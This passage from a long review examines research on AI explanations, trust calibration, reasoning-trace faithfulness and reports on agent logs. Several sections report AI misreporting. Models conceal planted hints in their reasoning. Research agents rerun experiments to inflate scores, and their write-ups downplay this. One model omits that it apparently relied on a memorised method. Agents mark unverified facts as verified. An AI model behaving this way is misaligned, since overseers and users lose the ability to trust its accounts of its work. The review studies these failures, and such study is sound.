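The second experiment used loans, a subject on which people had some idea of what should matter. For 394 participants, the old model's explanations cited features that seem irrelevant, such as the applicant's state or the month of the loan, and the most altered explanations cited sensible ones, such as income and credit score. For another 412, the change went the other way. Compared with people whose explanations stayed the same, satisfaction rose by 0.38 standard deviations when the reasons became more sensible and fell by 0.39 when they became less so. Trust ratings also rose and fell, but by less (0.27 and 0.20), and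 these effects were at the edge of statistical significance. Again, the changes had no reliable effect on how often people followed the advice.

Trusting a model more when its reasons improve can be reasonable. A lending model that relies on credit scores is more likely to keep making good predictions than one that relies on the month of the application. But participants couldn't check whether the new reasons would remain reliable, and they got no feedback on whether the advice was right. A developer could exploit this by making an update's explanations more agreeable without improving its advice.

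Wang and Yin also found that people who perceived a bigger change in the explanations tended to think the new model was more accurate. This held in both experiments among people who had correctly learned the old model's patterns (98 in the mushroom experiment and 232 in the loan experiment), who were the only people included in the analysis. Both opinions came from the same questionnaire, so the analysis can't establish that one caused the other. The result is consistent with the gridworld participants' tendency to accept harmful updates. Wang and Yin suggest that people expect new versions to be better because companies advertise new products that way.

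The researchers' measure of reliance may have missed some effects. Participants made their own decision, saw the advice and then decided again. The researchers counted how often the final decision matched the advice, including cases where the participant had already agreed with it. Relative AI reliance excludes those cases, so it would have been more sensitive to changes in how people used the advice.

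### Showing drift during a conversation

A language-model chatbot's behaviour can change within minutes without any policy update, because each reply depends on the conversation so far. A friendly assistant may, for example, become colder or more flattering. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, built a display meant to reveal this drift as it happens.

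The display tracks six traits: empathy, toxicity, romanticness, sycophancy (flattering the user or giving in to her views), sophistication and roboticness. To measure empathy, the researchers first had the model, a small one called Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answer questions under instructions to be empathetic and then under instructions to be unempathetic. They averaged the network's internal activations for each set of answers and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, v, that separates the two kinds of behaviour. During a conversation, the software takes the activations just before each reply, a, and calculates

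score = (a · v) ÷ |v|²

This measures how far the network's current state extends along the empathy direction. A score of 0.5 means it extends half the length of v. The software then rescales the scores to run from −1 (unempathetic) to 1 (empathetic), so that traits are comparable. A circular chart shows the current scores, a second panel shows how a trait has changed from message to message, and a label marks the trait that has just changed most.

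Karny and colleagues tested the display with 246 people, who each had two ten-minute conversations. Nobody saw scores in the first. In the second, 81 people saw none, 85 saw a fixed chart based only on the chatbot's initial instructions, and 80 saw the full display. After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot on all six traits. The researchers calculated the typical gap between these ratings and the chatbot's average scores.

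In the first conversation, the gap was about 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale only 2 points wide. In the second, people who saw either chart came 0.36 standard deviations closer to the scores than those who saw neither. The full display beat the fixed chart by 0.32 standard deviations (p = 0.037). Only the people who saw no scores became more confident during the study that they could predict the chatbot.

One participant's fixed chart became outdated during the conversation. It showed slight empathy (0.08), but after the participant asked about retirement savings, the chatbot's empathy score fell to −0.65 and stayed low. The participant ignored the chart, found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring", and rated its empathy at −0.7. Another participant used a fixed chart to guide their ratings and judged the chatbot mildly sycophantic, although its scores had indicated honesty for most of the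 conversation.

The main weakness is that Karny and colleagues graded people against the same scores that the display showed. Someone who repeated what they remembered from the chart would have done well, whether or not the chart was right. The researchers reply that participants had to judge the whole conversation, not copy a single reading. But participants could do that by averaging several readings, so the task still tested how well they read the display.

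One participant with the full display asked the chatbot for advice on making friends, ignored the chart and judged the replies by reading them. The participant gave the chatbot the highest possible rating for empathy, although its empathy score was negative after every message and averaged −0.38. Karny and colleagues count this rating as a large error. The score could equally be wrong, since the replies did read as supportive and they are what affects a user looking for support.

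The researchers validated the scores against instructions they had written to call for different levels of each trait, not against the conversations people had. The scores closely followed the requested levels, and three people who rated a sample of the instructions mostly agreed with those levels. In simulated conversations, messages designed to make the assistant more empathetic raised its empathy score by 0.66 on average, but those designed to make it more sycophantic raised its sycophancy score by only 0.06. Either the assistant barely became more sycophantic, or the display is least sensitive to one of the traits users most need to notice. Independent readers could help distinguish these possibilities by rating the replies without seeing the scores.

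## Reasoning traces shown to people who cannot check the answer

The participants in Karny and colleagues' experiment had a chart to help them judge the chatbot, but most people who use a language model have only its text. That text may include a reasoning trace, which some models write before answering and readers often take for a record of how the model reached its answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether traces and other explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones, or just make them more likely to accept both.

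### Problems beyond the participants' reach

Palod and colleagues asked participants to judge answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from a highly competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. One problem was to find the integral of x² cos x ÷ (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2. The researchers wanted people who couldn't check the answers, because someone who can solve the integral will compare her result with the model's instead of relying on an explanation, and the experiment would then mostly measure her skill at calculus. But someone who had never seen an integral would find every explanation equally hard to follow. The researchers therefore recruited high-school graduates, who had studied these subjects but not to the level of the exam.

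Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose full traces are public, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong, so accepting everything would earn no more than guessing. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five displays:

1. the answer alone;
2. the answer with the full reasoning trace;
3. the answer with a summary of the trace, which is roughly what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users;
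4. the answer with an argument that it was correct;
5. the answer with arguments for and against it.

A different model wrote the arguments after DeepSeek-R1 had answered, so they couldn't be a record of how DeepSeek-R1 reached its answer. For the one-sided argument, that model was told to explain why the answer was correct, even when the answer was wrong.

### Which answers people accepted

Half the answers were wrong, so a group's accuracy is the average of two rates: the share of right answers it accepted and the share of wrong answers it rejected. It follows that

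wrong answers accepted = 1 + right answers accepted − 2 × accuracy

For the reasoning trace, this is 1 + 0.760 − 2 × 0.604 = 0.552, or about 55%. The table gives the results for all five groups. The researchers use "false trust" to mean the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Rated helpful |
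|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.8% | 61% | 53% | 47% | – |
| Reasoning trace | 60.4% | 76% | 55% | 42% | 57% |
| Summary of the trace | 56.2% | 65% | 52% | 44% | 64% |
| Argument for | 58.3% | 75% | 58% | 44% | 83% |
| Arguments for and against | 60.4% | 68% | 47% | 41% | 72% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the two-sided arguments really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures for the trace don't support this. An explanation that persuaded without informing would raise acceptance of right and wrong answers by similar amounts. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by 2. The acceptance rates the paper reports directly for wrong answers differ slightly from this and show no increase, at 54.2% with the answer alone and 54.0% with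 the trace. People who saw the trace were as accurate overall as those who saw the two-sided arguments.

The conclusion fits the one-sided argument somewhat better. That argument raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by 5, and it led people to accept more wrong answers than any other display did.

The statistical tests don't settle the matter, because they compare every display with the two-sided arguments and never compare the trace with the answer alone. The trace and the two-sided arguments did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.93) or in wrong answers accepted (p = 0.14). People who saw both sides were significantly more accurate than those who saw only the answer (p = 0.032). Trace readers were just as accurate as those who saw both sides, so the same test would probably have shown a significant advantage for the trace over the answer alone. A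 rough calculation that treats every judgement as independent suggests that the increase in right answers accepted with the trace is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.03).

None of this evidence is strong. The paper also reports a simpler comparison, in which the advantage of two-sided arguments over the answer alone could be anywhere from −2.6 to 17 percentage points. The reduction in accepted wrong answers was not significant either (p = 0.16). The safest reading is that traces helped people recognise right answers but didn't help them catch wrong ones.

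False trust was highest, at 47%, among people who saw no explanation. Palod and colleagues attribute this to their limited knowledge, which left them unable to tell right answers from wrong ones without an explanation. This is plausible, since about half the answers a person accepts by guessing will be wrong. But it implies that the explanations, including the trace, gave people some useful information. False trust can also fall when people catch no more errors but accept more right answers. By the paper's direct count, trace readers accepted 54 of 100 wrong answers and 75 of 100 right ones, so 54 of the 129 answers they accepted, or 42%, were wrong. Had they accepted only 60 of the right answers, their false trust would have been 54 of 114, or 47%.

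The screening was imperfect, since some participants said they already knew the answer to a problem. The study was designed for problems that participants couldn't solve. When they said they couldn't solve one, they were right 59% of the time with the trace, 57% with both sides and 47% with the answer alone. False trust was also slightly lower with the trace than with both sides. When participants said they knew the answer, they were right more often with the answer alone (80%) than with the trace (64%), though these figures probably come from few judgements. Reading a long trace may have led some of them to doubt what they knew.

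### Helpful explanations and likely errors

Participants also rated whether each explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They rated the trace lowest, although it was the only text DeepSeek-R1 had produced while working out the answer. The highest rating went to the one-sided argument, whose author had seen only the question and the answer.

People accepted 87% of the answers whose trace they had found helpful and 36% of the rest. The published percentages imply that 45% of the answers with helpful traces were wrong, compared with 56% of the others. An unhelpful trace was therefore a weak sign that the answer was wrong, and people gave it far too much weight.

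The two-sided arguments may have worked by making people more cautious. In the published example, the model's answer to the integral is right. The case against it lists mistakes someone might have made, such as misapplying a symmetry rule, but doesn't identify any that DeepSeek-R1 made. A reader can't learn much about the answer from this list, though it might remind her that the answer could be wrong.

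Caution helps less when the model is more reliable. Suppose people's acceptance rates stayed the same but the model was right 90% of the time. Trace readers would then judge 0.9 × 76% + 0.1 × 45% = 73% of answers correctly, and people who read both sides would judge 66% correctly. Someone who accepted everything would score 90%. In practice, people would probably adjust to a better model, and in some jobs accepting one wrong answer does more harm than rejecting many right ones. But the ranking of the five displays depends on how often the model is wrong.

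### Planting a hint in the question

A trace can help someone judge an answer and still misdescribe how the model reached it. Researchers test the faithfulness of traces by intervention, as others did by moving the bricks in Breakout. They plant a hint in the question and check whether the trace mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 498 multiple-choice questions and 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download:

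1. The model answers the question without a hint.
2. It answers again with a hint that points to a wrong option, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
3. If the model switches to that option, Young counts the hint as having influenced it.
4. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, reads the trace and judges whether the reasoning relies on the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers whose traces acknowledge the hint. If a hint changes 100 answers and 60 traces acknowledge it, the other 40 give a different basis for the answer. A few of those changes may be due to chance, since each model answered each question only once without a hint.

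Young reports that Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In Young's own test, the rates ranged from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and averaged 70%. Larger models were not consistently more faithful. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75%, almost twice its 2025 figure, but this doesn't show that the model had improved. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement, and the provider may have updated the model.

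The results also depend heavily on how researchers define an acknowledgement. In a second method, Young counted a trace as faithful if it contained certain phrases, such as "the professor said", and sent the remaining traces to a panel of three language models.

| Hint | Faithful according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Faithful according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 36% | 69% |
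| A professor believes this answer | 54% | 97% |
| The question's hidden data contain this answer | 70% | 60% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 78% | 81% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79% | 88% |

The professor's hint has one of the lowest rates by the first method and the highest by the second, probably because many traces mention the professor and then present the answer as the result of independent reasoning. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh among the 12 models by one method and first by the other. Young did not have people label a sample of traces, so it is hard to say which method is more accurate.

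People who see only a model's final answer learn much less about the hints that influenced it than those who see its reasoning trace. In a keyword search, about 88% of traces mentioned the hint, compared with 29% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young (2026) interprets the gap as systematic suppression, but it may have arisen because the instructions told the models to select exactly one option, which gave them little reason to discuss the hint in the answer. Even reading both does not always reveal the hint's influence. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* reports that in 12% of cases where a model followed a misleading hint, neither the trace nor the answer acknowledged it.

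*Thought Branches* (2025) suggests that a hint might also work gradually, slightly biasing each step of the reasoning until the answer changes, without appearing anywhere in the text. Researchers can test this by restarting the model many times from different points in its trace and seeing where the answer begins to shift. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts the influence into the trace itself. One inserted passage is an instruction to avoid mentioning Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name. As the title indicates, inserted reasoning can change a model's answer without the model disclosing it.

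Whether a reader needs a faithful trace depends on what she can check. A mathematician can check a derivation line by line, and if it is valid, it doesn't matter what prompted the model to write it. A student who can't follow the steps can only judge whether the model's approach seems sensible. A derivation the model produced to fit a professor's supposed opinion could look just as sensible to her. Palod and colleagues didn't plant any hints, so their results don't show how people would deal with such a trace.

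### The case against explanations

Researchers disagree about whether explanations can improve trust calibration at all. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), by Bansal, Wu and colleagues, reports an influential experiment that supports the sceptics. The experiment used tasks that people and the AI did about equally well, so that people couldn't improve their results just by accepting the AI's answers. According to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, explanations in such tasks seemed to make people accept more of the AI's answers, right or wrong, even when humans had written the explanations.

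In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that trying to explain opaque models to end users is misconceived. They contend that an accurate explanation of a large network is too complex for most users, and that simplifying it enough for them to follow leaves out or misstates what the network does. They propose that qualified experts test and certify AI systems instead. They compare this to paracetamol (acetaminophen), which doctors have used safely for decades on the strength of clinical trials, although nobody fully understands how it works.

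As part of their evidence against explanations, Afroogh and colleagues cite a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. Advice from a biased AI, given with explanations, reduced the clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations didn't help them notice the bias. This is a serious failure, but it doesn't show that the explanations lowered accuracy, since the biased advice could have done so without them. Afroogh and colleagues also object that explanations can lower trust by revealing a system's limits, though they acknowledge that lower trust may be the right response.

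Certification can establish that a model is right 95% of the time, which helps a hospital decide whether to buy it. But the doctor using it, like Palod and colleagues' participants, still has to judge whether a particular answer is right. The dilemma also doesn't rule out explanations that give the user a way to check the network's answer without describing the network itself.

### Making an answer cheaper to check

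Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps people make better decisions with AI advice only if it lets them check the AI's answer. They want the person and the AI together to do better than either alone, which requires the person to catch some of the AI's mistakes. For this purpose, they consider faithfulness largely irrelevant. Their main example is a large maze. Finding the way out may take a long search, but anyone can follow the AI's proposed route and check that it never crosses a wall. A list of the features that most influenced a prediction about reoffending doesn't allow such a check, even if the list is perfectly accurate.

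Fok and Weld reviewed 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five the team did better than the person or the AI alone. Of the 24 in which it did not, the team had such an advantage in only three. In those three, which include both tasks from Bansal, Wu and colleagues' experiment, the team had the same advantage when people saw only the AI's answers and its confidence. The difference is large, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and could see how each experiment had turned out. The five successes also involved mazes and question answering, where answers are unusually easy to check.

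Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea more directly in five experiments with 731 people. Participants chose which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's route highlighted. When the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall.

The theory behind the experiments treats over-reliance as a choice about effort. Suppose a correct answer is worth 50 cents to someone. If the AI is wrong one time in five, checking its answer gains her at most 0.2 × 50 = 10 cents on average, so she will check only if avoiding the effort seems worth less than 10 cents. An explanation reduces over-reliance if it brings the effort of checking below that level. In a small maze, she can easily find the exit without help, so the highlighted route saves her little effort.

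In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted route made no difference to over-reliance in mazes of 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 squares. In mazes of 50 × 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. The researchers had expected a benefit in the 25 × 25 mazes too. In later experiments, over-reliance fell further when the explanation was easier to check, and it also fell when a correct answer earned more money. These results count against the view that explanations inevitably make people more compliant. But the conditions were ideal, because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. A mistake in a language model's derivation can look normal to someone who doesn't know the subject.

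The exam problems therefore lie between the maze and the reoffending prediction. A trace makes the integral much easier to check for someone who knows calculus. Palod and colleagues' participants knew some calculus and may have been able to confirm a few familiar steps. That could explain why the trace helped them recognise right answers, although the experiment didn't test this. They may instead have responded to how confident the trace sounded. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) varies both the correctness of the reasoning and its tone, which could separate these two explanations.

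### Making people think first

Designers can also make people engage with a decision before they rely on the AI, a technique called cognitive forcing. The software might make them wait for the explanation or commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) in which such measures reduced acceptance of both wrong and right answers from the AI, and people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Cognitive forcing makes it harder to skip the thinking, whereas a highlighted route makes the thinking easier. Having to think first may not help much if people can't solve the problem at all.

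*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports on two tournaments in which teams drawn from 23 experienced trivia players, who were well able to think for themselves, competed with the help of 16 AI agents. In one part of the game, each team agreed on an answer, saw the answers, explanations and confidence scores of two agents, and then gave its final answer. The initial answers were right 43% of the time and the final ones 82%. At least one of the two agents was right in 78% of cases, so the teams did slightly better than they would have by always choosing the better of the two agents' answers.

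In one question, an agent had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. It answered carbon with 93% confidence. Its explanation used the right method but got the arithmetic wrong, so anyone who knew that boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9 could see that the answer should be element 7, nitrogen. The confidence score did not help here, and in general, decisions that teams based on confidence scores were right only 52% of the time.

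Teams were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. But the comparison was not randomised, and better agents may have cited more clues. The presence of quotations was one of the best predictors of which explanation a team would follow, but not of whether the agent was right. Explanations that tied their reasoning to evidence in the question were more likely to be followed and more likely to come from an agent that was right.

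Gor and colleagues report that teams failed to adopt a right answer from an agent in only 3.9% of cases and gave up a right answer for a wrong one in only 1.7%. The main exception was when one agent agreed with a team's wrong answer while another had the right one. Teams then missed the right answer 64.5% of the time. Committing to an answer first may have contributed by giving teams a position to defend.

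Evidence is mixed on whether citations help people with tasks other than trivia questions. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but that citations can also increase trust when the sources offer little support. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people used a language model to answer questions about research papers, with an interface that linked each claim to its evidence. They trusted the model less than with a standard interface, but did not rely on it significantly less. A link makes the evidence easier to find, but the reader still has to open the link and decide whether the evidence supports the claim.

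### Warning people in advance

If users can't check individual answers, developers might at least tell them where a system is weak. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 418 people in the UK, who each looked at 15 AI assessments of skin lesions. Every assessment came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a saliency map. Beforehand, one group saw no example assessments, and three others saw confident examples, unconfident ones or one of each. A fifth group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the result.

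The warning had no reliable effect on people's general trust in the system after the researchers adjusted for their initial trust. It did affect their ratings of individual assessments compared with the group that saw no examples, but only on some measures of calibration. Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no clear difference. People's ratings depended more on which 15 cases they saw.

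Ventura and colleagues compared people's average ratings with overall figures such as the AI's accuracy. As with the cadets' rate of following the robot, the averages can match these figures even if people can't tell good assessments from bad ones. The participants didn't improve with experience, which is unsurprising because they never found out which assessments were right.

The trivia players did find out which answers were correct, and they improved. When their two agents disagreed and one was right, teams chose the right one 27% of the time early in the tournaments and 75% later. They had no information beforehand about any agent's accuracy, but increasingly picked the better ones as teammates.

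Teams also had to make one decision without the help of an explanation, because they made it before the agent had produced any output. In another part of the game, an agent could answer on the team's behalf as soon as it was confident enough, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. The team's only control was to silence the agent for the rest of the game. Eight of the nine teams gained points by doing so, capturing 79% of the gain that perfect foresight would have allowed. But 73% of the decisions to silence an agent came later than ideal, often after it had lost the team points. Another 18% came almost ten questions too early on average, after a few early mistakes had led a team to give up on an agent that would have helped.

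## Reports of what a language-model agent did over a long task

The trivia teams could read an agent's explanation quickly because each agent had only answered a question. An agent that books travel or does research may search, open pages, run code and send messages dozens of times before it replies. Its execution trace, the record of these steps and their results, can be too long for anyone to read. In one experiment described below, a trace and its accompanying instructions could exceed 250,000 tokens, roughly the length of two novels.

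Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight to Lisbon that lands before 6 p.m. on 14 May, and a hotel under £120 a night within 1 km of a conference venue. A much shortened log might look like this:

| Step | Agent's action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for flights | One lands at 15:40 and costs £140 |
| 2 | Book the flight | Confirmed |
| 3 | Search for hotels within 1 km of the venue | Error: timed out |
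| 4 | Repeat the search | Error: timed out |
| 5 | Search for Lisbon hotels under £120 | Hotel Aurora, £95, non-refundable |
| 6 | Book Hotel Aurora | Confirmed |
| 7 | Reply to the user | "Your flight and a hotel near the venue are booked" |

The reply doesn't tell the user that the agent failed to find out how far the hotel is from the venue, or that she can't get her money back if it turns out to be across the city. She needs to know both, so a faithful report must include them. It can leave out the second timeout, the confirmation codes and the time of each call, because they wouldn't change what she believes or decides.

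*HANSEL* (2026), a paper on checking web agents' work after a task, points out that users can verify a summary only by going back to what the agent did. But the full log of a shopping task may be mostly failed searches. Links to the agent's sources don't always help either. For example, if the agent filtered a list of hotels by location, the link may open the unfiltered list.

### From a log to a report

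Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, describe a way to turn a log into a step-by-step report and a short narrative for ordinary users. It works as follows:

1. Software converts the log into a standard sequence of steps. It separates what the agent wrote, such as notes and search terms, from what its tools returned.
2. A language model splits the user's request into requirements that someone could check one by one, such as the arrival time and the price of the room.
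3. At each step, the model proposes which requirements the agent's next action treats as settled, and which ones the log supports. It must cite a log entry each time.
4. Ordinary code discards any proposal with a missing or unsuitable citation. An optional check tests whether the cited text really supports the requirement.
5. Fixed rules compare the agent's behaviour with the evidence and give each requirement one of eight labels.
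6. A language model writes the narrative from the finished report, under instructions to add nothing else.

The labels cover every combination of behaviour and evidence:

| Agent acts as if the requirement is settled | Evidence in its own text | Evidence from its tools | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self grounded |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded |
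| No | No | No | Genuine gap |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded |
| No | Yes | No | Missed internal evidence |
| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed recognition |

After the two timeouts, the hotel's distance from the venue is a "genuine gap", because the agent has no evidence about it and hasn't yet acted as if it did. When the agent books Hotel Aurora anyway, the label changes to "ungrounded". The price is "externally grounded", because the listing gives it as £95.

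Vineis and colleagues count the first four labels as agreement between behaviour and evidence, which is too lenient for the self-grounded cases. If the agent had written "Hotel Aurora is close to the venue" in its notes before booking, that unsupported sentence could count as evidence. A careful reader would still see that no tool had confirmed the distance, but the report wouldn't show a mismatch.

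The labels also don't distinguish missing evidence from contrary evidence. If the listing had placed the hotel 6 km from the venue, the booking would still be "ungrounded", as it is when the log contains nothing about distance. The non-refundable rate would get no label, because in the experiments the software drew up the list of requirements from the request before it analysed any steps, and this user hadn't mentioned refunds.

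### How accurate the reports were

Vineis and colleagues tested the method on 548 traces from agents that answered questions using tools such as web search and a calculator. They compared it with having the same language model fill in the whole report in one go, and with having it write a narrative directly from the trace. For 32 of the traces, a person built a reference report by hand.

The researchers then measured how many entries in each report matched the reference, where an entry is one requirement at one step. The full method scored 0.82 and the one-step version 0.06. An entry counted as wrong if any part of it was, including the citation, so the lower score doesn't mean that 94% of the content in the one-step reports was false. The full method's accuracy also depended on the log. It scored 0.90 for an agent whose logs recorded each tool call, but 0.64 for one whose logs consisted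 mainly of its reasoning.

People rated 97% of the full method's narratives as satisfactory overall, compared with 31% of those written directly from the trace. Of the direct narratives, 73% got a positive rating for covering the essentials, but 46% got the lowest rating for faithfulness to the trace. When the full method's narrator worked from the one-step reports instead, the share rated satisfactory fell to 55%. Ratings of the writing itself changed little, so the main benefit came from the content of the report.

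A language model that rated the same narratives was more lenient than people. Of 23 direct narratives that both rated, the model approved 83% overall and people approved 22%. The model detected unfaithful narratives better when it could compare them with the full method's report. With the report, it caught 14 of the 16 narratives that people had judged unfaithful, but it also rejected about 20 of the 70 that people had accepted.

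The human raters could compare each narrative with the reference, which an ordinary user would not have. Vineis and colleagues did not test whether the narrative alone would help a user notice that the agent had never checked the hotel's distance.

### Finding the fault in a particular run

Chaduvula and colleagues found that feature attribution can't reliably locate the fault in a particular run, which is one reason to work from logs. Its rankings for single predictions were stable for a simple model that sorted job adverts into IT and non-IT by the words they contained. The correlation was 0.86 for that model but only 0.61 for a small neural network doing the same task, so attribution wasn't always very stable even for single predictions.

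For the agents, GPT-5 read each log from a test of airline customer service and flagged whether the agent had broken any of six rules, such as the rule to keep track of the task's state. The researchers fitted a model that predicted success from these flags, then used an attribution method called SHAP to measure how much each flag influenced the predictions. This produced one ranking of the flags across all runs, with failure to follow the user's intent at the top. The ranking might help a developer decide what to fix first, but the traveller couldn't use it to find which step of her booking went wrong.

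Each flag refers to an individual run, but the flagged error didn't necessarily make the run fail. The published percentages imply that GPT-5 flagged 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones for losing track of state, although the paper's overall results list 22 failures and 28 successes. Errors in using tools were more common in successful runs, perhaps because the agents could recover from them. The experiment shows that reading the log produces a specific, checkable claim about each run. It doesn't show how often the claim is right, because Chaduvula and colleagues did not compare the flags with faults that people had identified.

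### What a log leaves unexplained

Even people who read a whole log may disagree about where a failure began. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used the language model Claude to analyse the complete logs of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 88 of them, people had already marked the decisive mistake, the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. Claude looked for the earliest fault that led to the failure. The fault it chose was within one step of the mistake people had marked in 59% of runs, but it was earlier in 37 runs, usually because the agents' plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption. Half the faults in these 88 runs occurred within the first 18% of the run.

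In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence of the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven of those runs. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it but carried on. In one run, an agent checking the distances to some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by trying again or changing the plan, but none of these responses fully removed the error. A report that an agent responded to a problem can therefore be true but falsely reassuring.

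Some failures came from the software around the agents rather than from the agents' decisions. In 25 of 58 runs from one part of the collection, the model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge, and the experiment's software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The people who labelled these runs blamed a different agent in 21 of them. To explain such a failure correctly, a report has to cover the software that runs the agents as well as the agents' actions. Wang and colleagues found these crashes with a simple text search, so this result is more reliable than the others, which rest on Claude's reading of the logs and were not checked by a human.

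These logs show what the agents did and what information they had, but not why they ignored the evidence. In the Lisbon example, the agent may have booked Hotel Aurora because the search by distance had failed, because the room was cheap, or because it had dropped the distance requirement. All three would produce the same first six steps. The agent might have written down a reason, but the experiments with planted hints showed that a model's stated reasons can leave out what influenced it. It would be better to rerun the agent from step 3 with a working search. If it found a suitable hotel nearby and still booked Hotel Aurora, the failed search would not explain its choice.

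Researchers can also look for the cause inside the network. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied a fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as it used live websites. At each step, the model had to choose from a list of available actions, but about a third of its 2,071 actions weren't on the list. For example, when asked to find a Tesla on a car dealer's website, the model tried to type into a search box that wasn't among its options.

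A simple classifier that read the network's internal activations could predict these errors before the model wrote anything. Given one invented action and one valid one, it rated the invented one as more suspect 80% of the time. The researchers then trained a similar classifier at a slightly later point and used it to adjust the activations. This corrected 85% of the invented actions but turned 7% of the valid ones into invented ones. At those rates, 1,000 actions would include about 96 invented ones instead of 326.

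The first signs of the error therefore appear where an ordinary log wouldn't record them. But Aghzal and colleagues couldn't fully explain why the model made the error. The adjustment was much less effective after they changed the format of the action list, which suggests that the classifier had partly learned the format. They also found no small group of components that accounted for the errors, and adjusting the most successful combination corrected only 8.9% of them.

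Their work also shows why rerunning an agent is difficult outside a controlled setting. The researchers removed the valid action the model had chosen, to try to create a matching case in which it would invent an action. The model did so only 38% of the time, and the new run diverged from the original after one step, so they could no longer compare the two.

### When the agent writes the report

The simplest way to get a report is to ask the agent for it. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), researchers at Epoch AI, a research group, relied on two agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to write up the experiments the agents had run. Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method for language models. The researchers compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol's method, adjusted for its slower training, achieved 15%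 of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's brought no improvement.

The write-ups gave a better impression than the transcripts. Both agents had rerun nearly identical experiments, which made a good score by chance more likely. If a useless method's scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the true average. The transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

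Both write-ups also described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or resembled earlier work. Owen and Bye note that the accounts weren't directly untrue. Someone who checked each sentence against the log might find nothing wrong. To catch the problem, a reviewer would have to start from the log and look for things the write-up should have included, such as the number of runs behind the best score.

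A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, did better on the task, but it had apparently memorised the human method during training. It didn't mention the method in its write-up, although it had searched the code for the method's initials. The search is in the log, so a reviewer can find it without relying on the model's account of its reasoning. A reviewer could also find the reruns in a list of commands, but couldn't tell from the list that the model recognised their effect, so reasoning traces can add useful evidence about an agent's conduct.

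### Before, during and after the task

Even a perfect report comes too late for some decisions. The traveller learns that her room is non-refundable only after the agent has booked it. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan et al., 2024) describes twelve challenges in communication between people and agents. Eight concern information that one side needs from the other, and most belong to a particular stage of the task. The table applies them to the trip to Lisbon.

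| Stage | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before | What can the agent do? | It can pay for bookings as well as search |
| Before | What should it achieve? | Arrange a work trip, not a holiday |
| Before | Which preferences should it respect? | A short walk matters more than a low price |
| Before an action | What is it about to do? | Book a room that the user can't cancel |
| During | What is it doing now? | Retrying a hotel search that has failed |
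| After | Did it achieve the goal? | It booked a hotel but didn't confirm the distance |
| After | Were there side effects? | It opened a credit card to get a cheaper flight |
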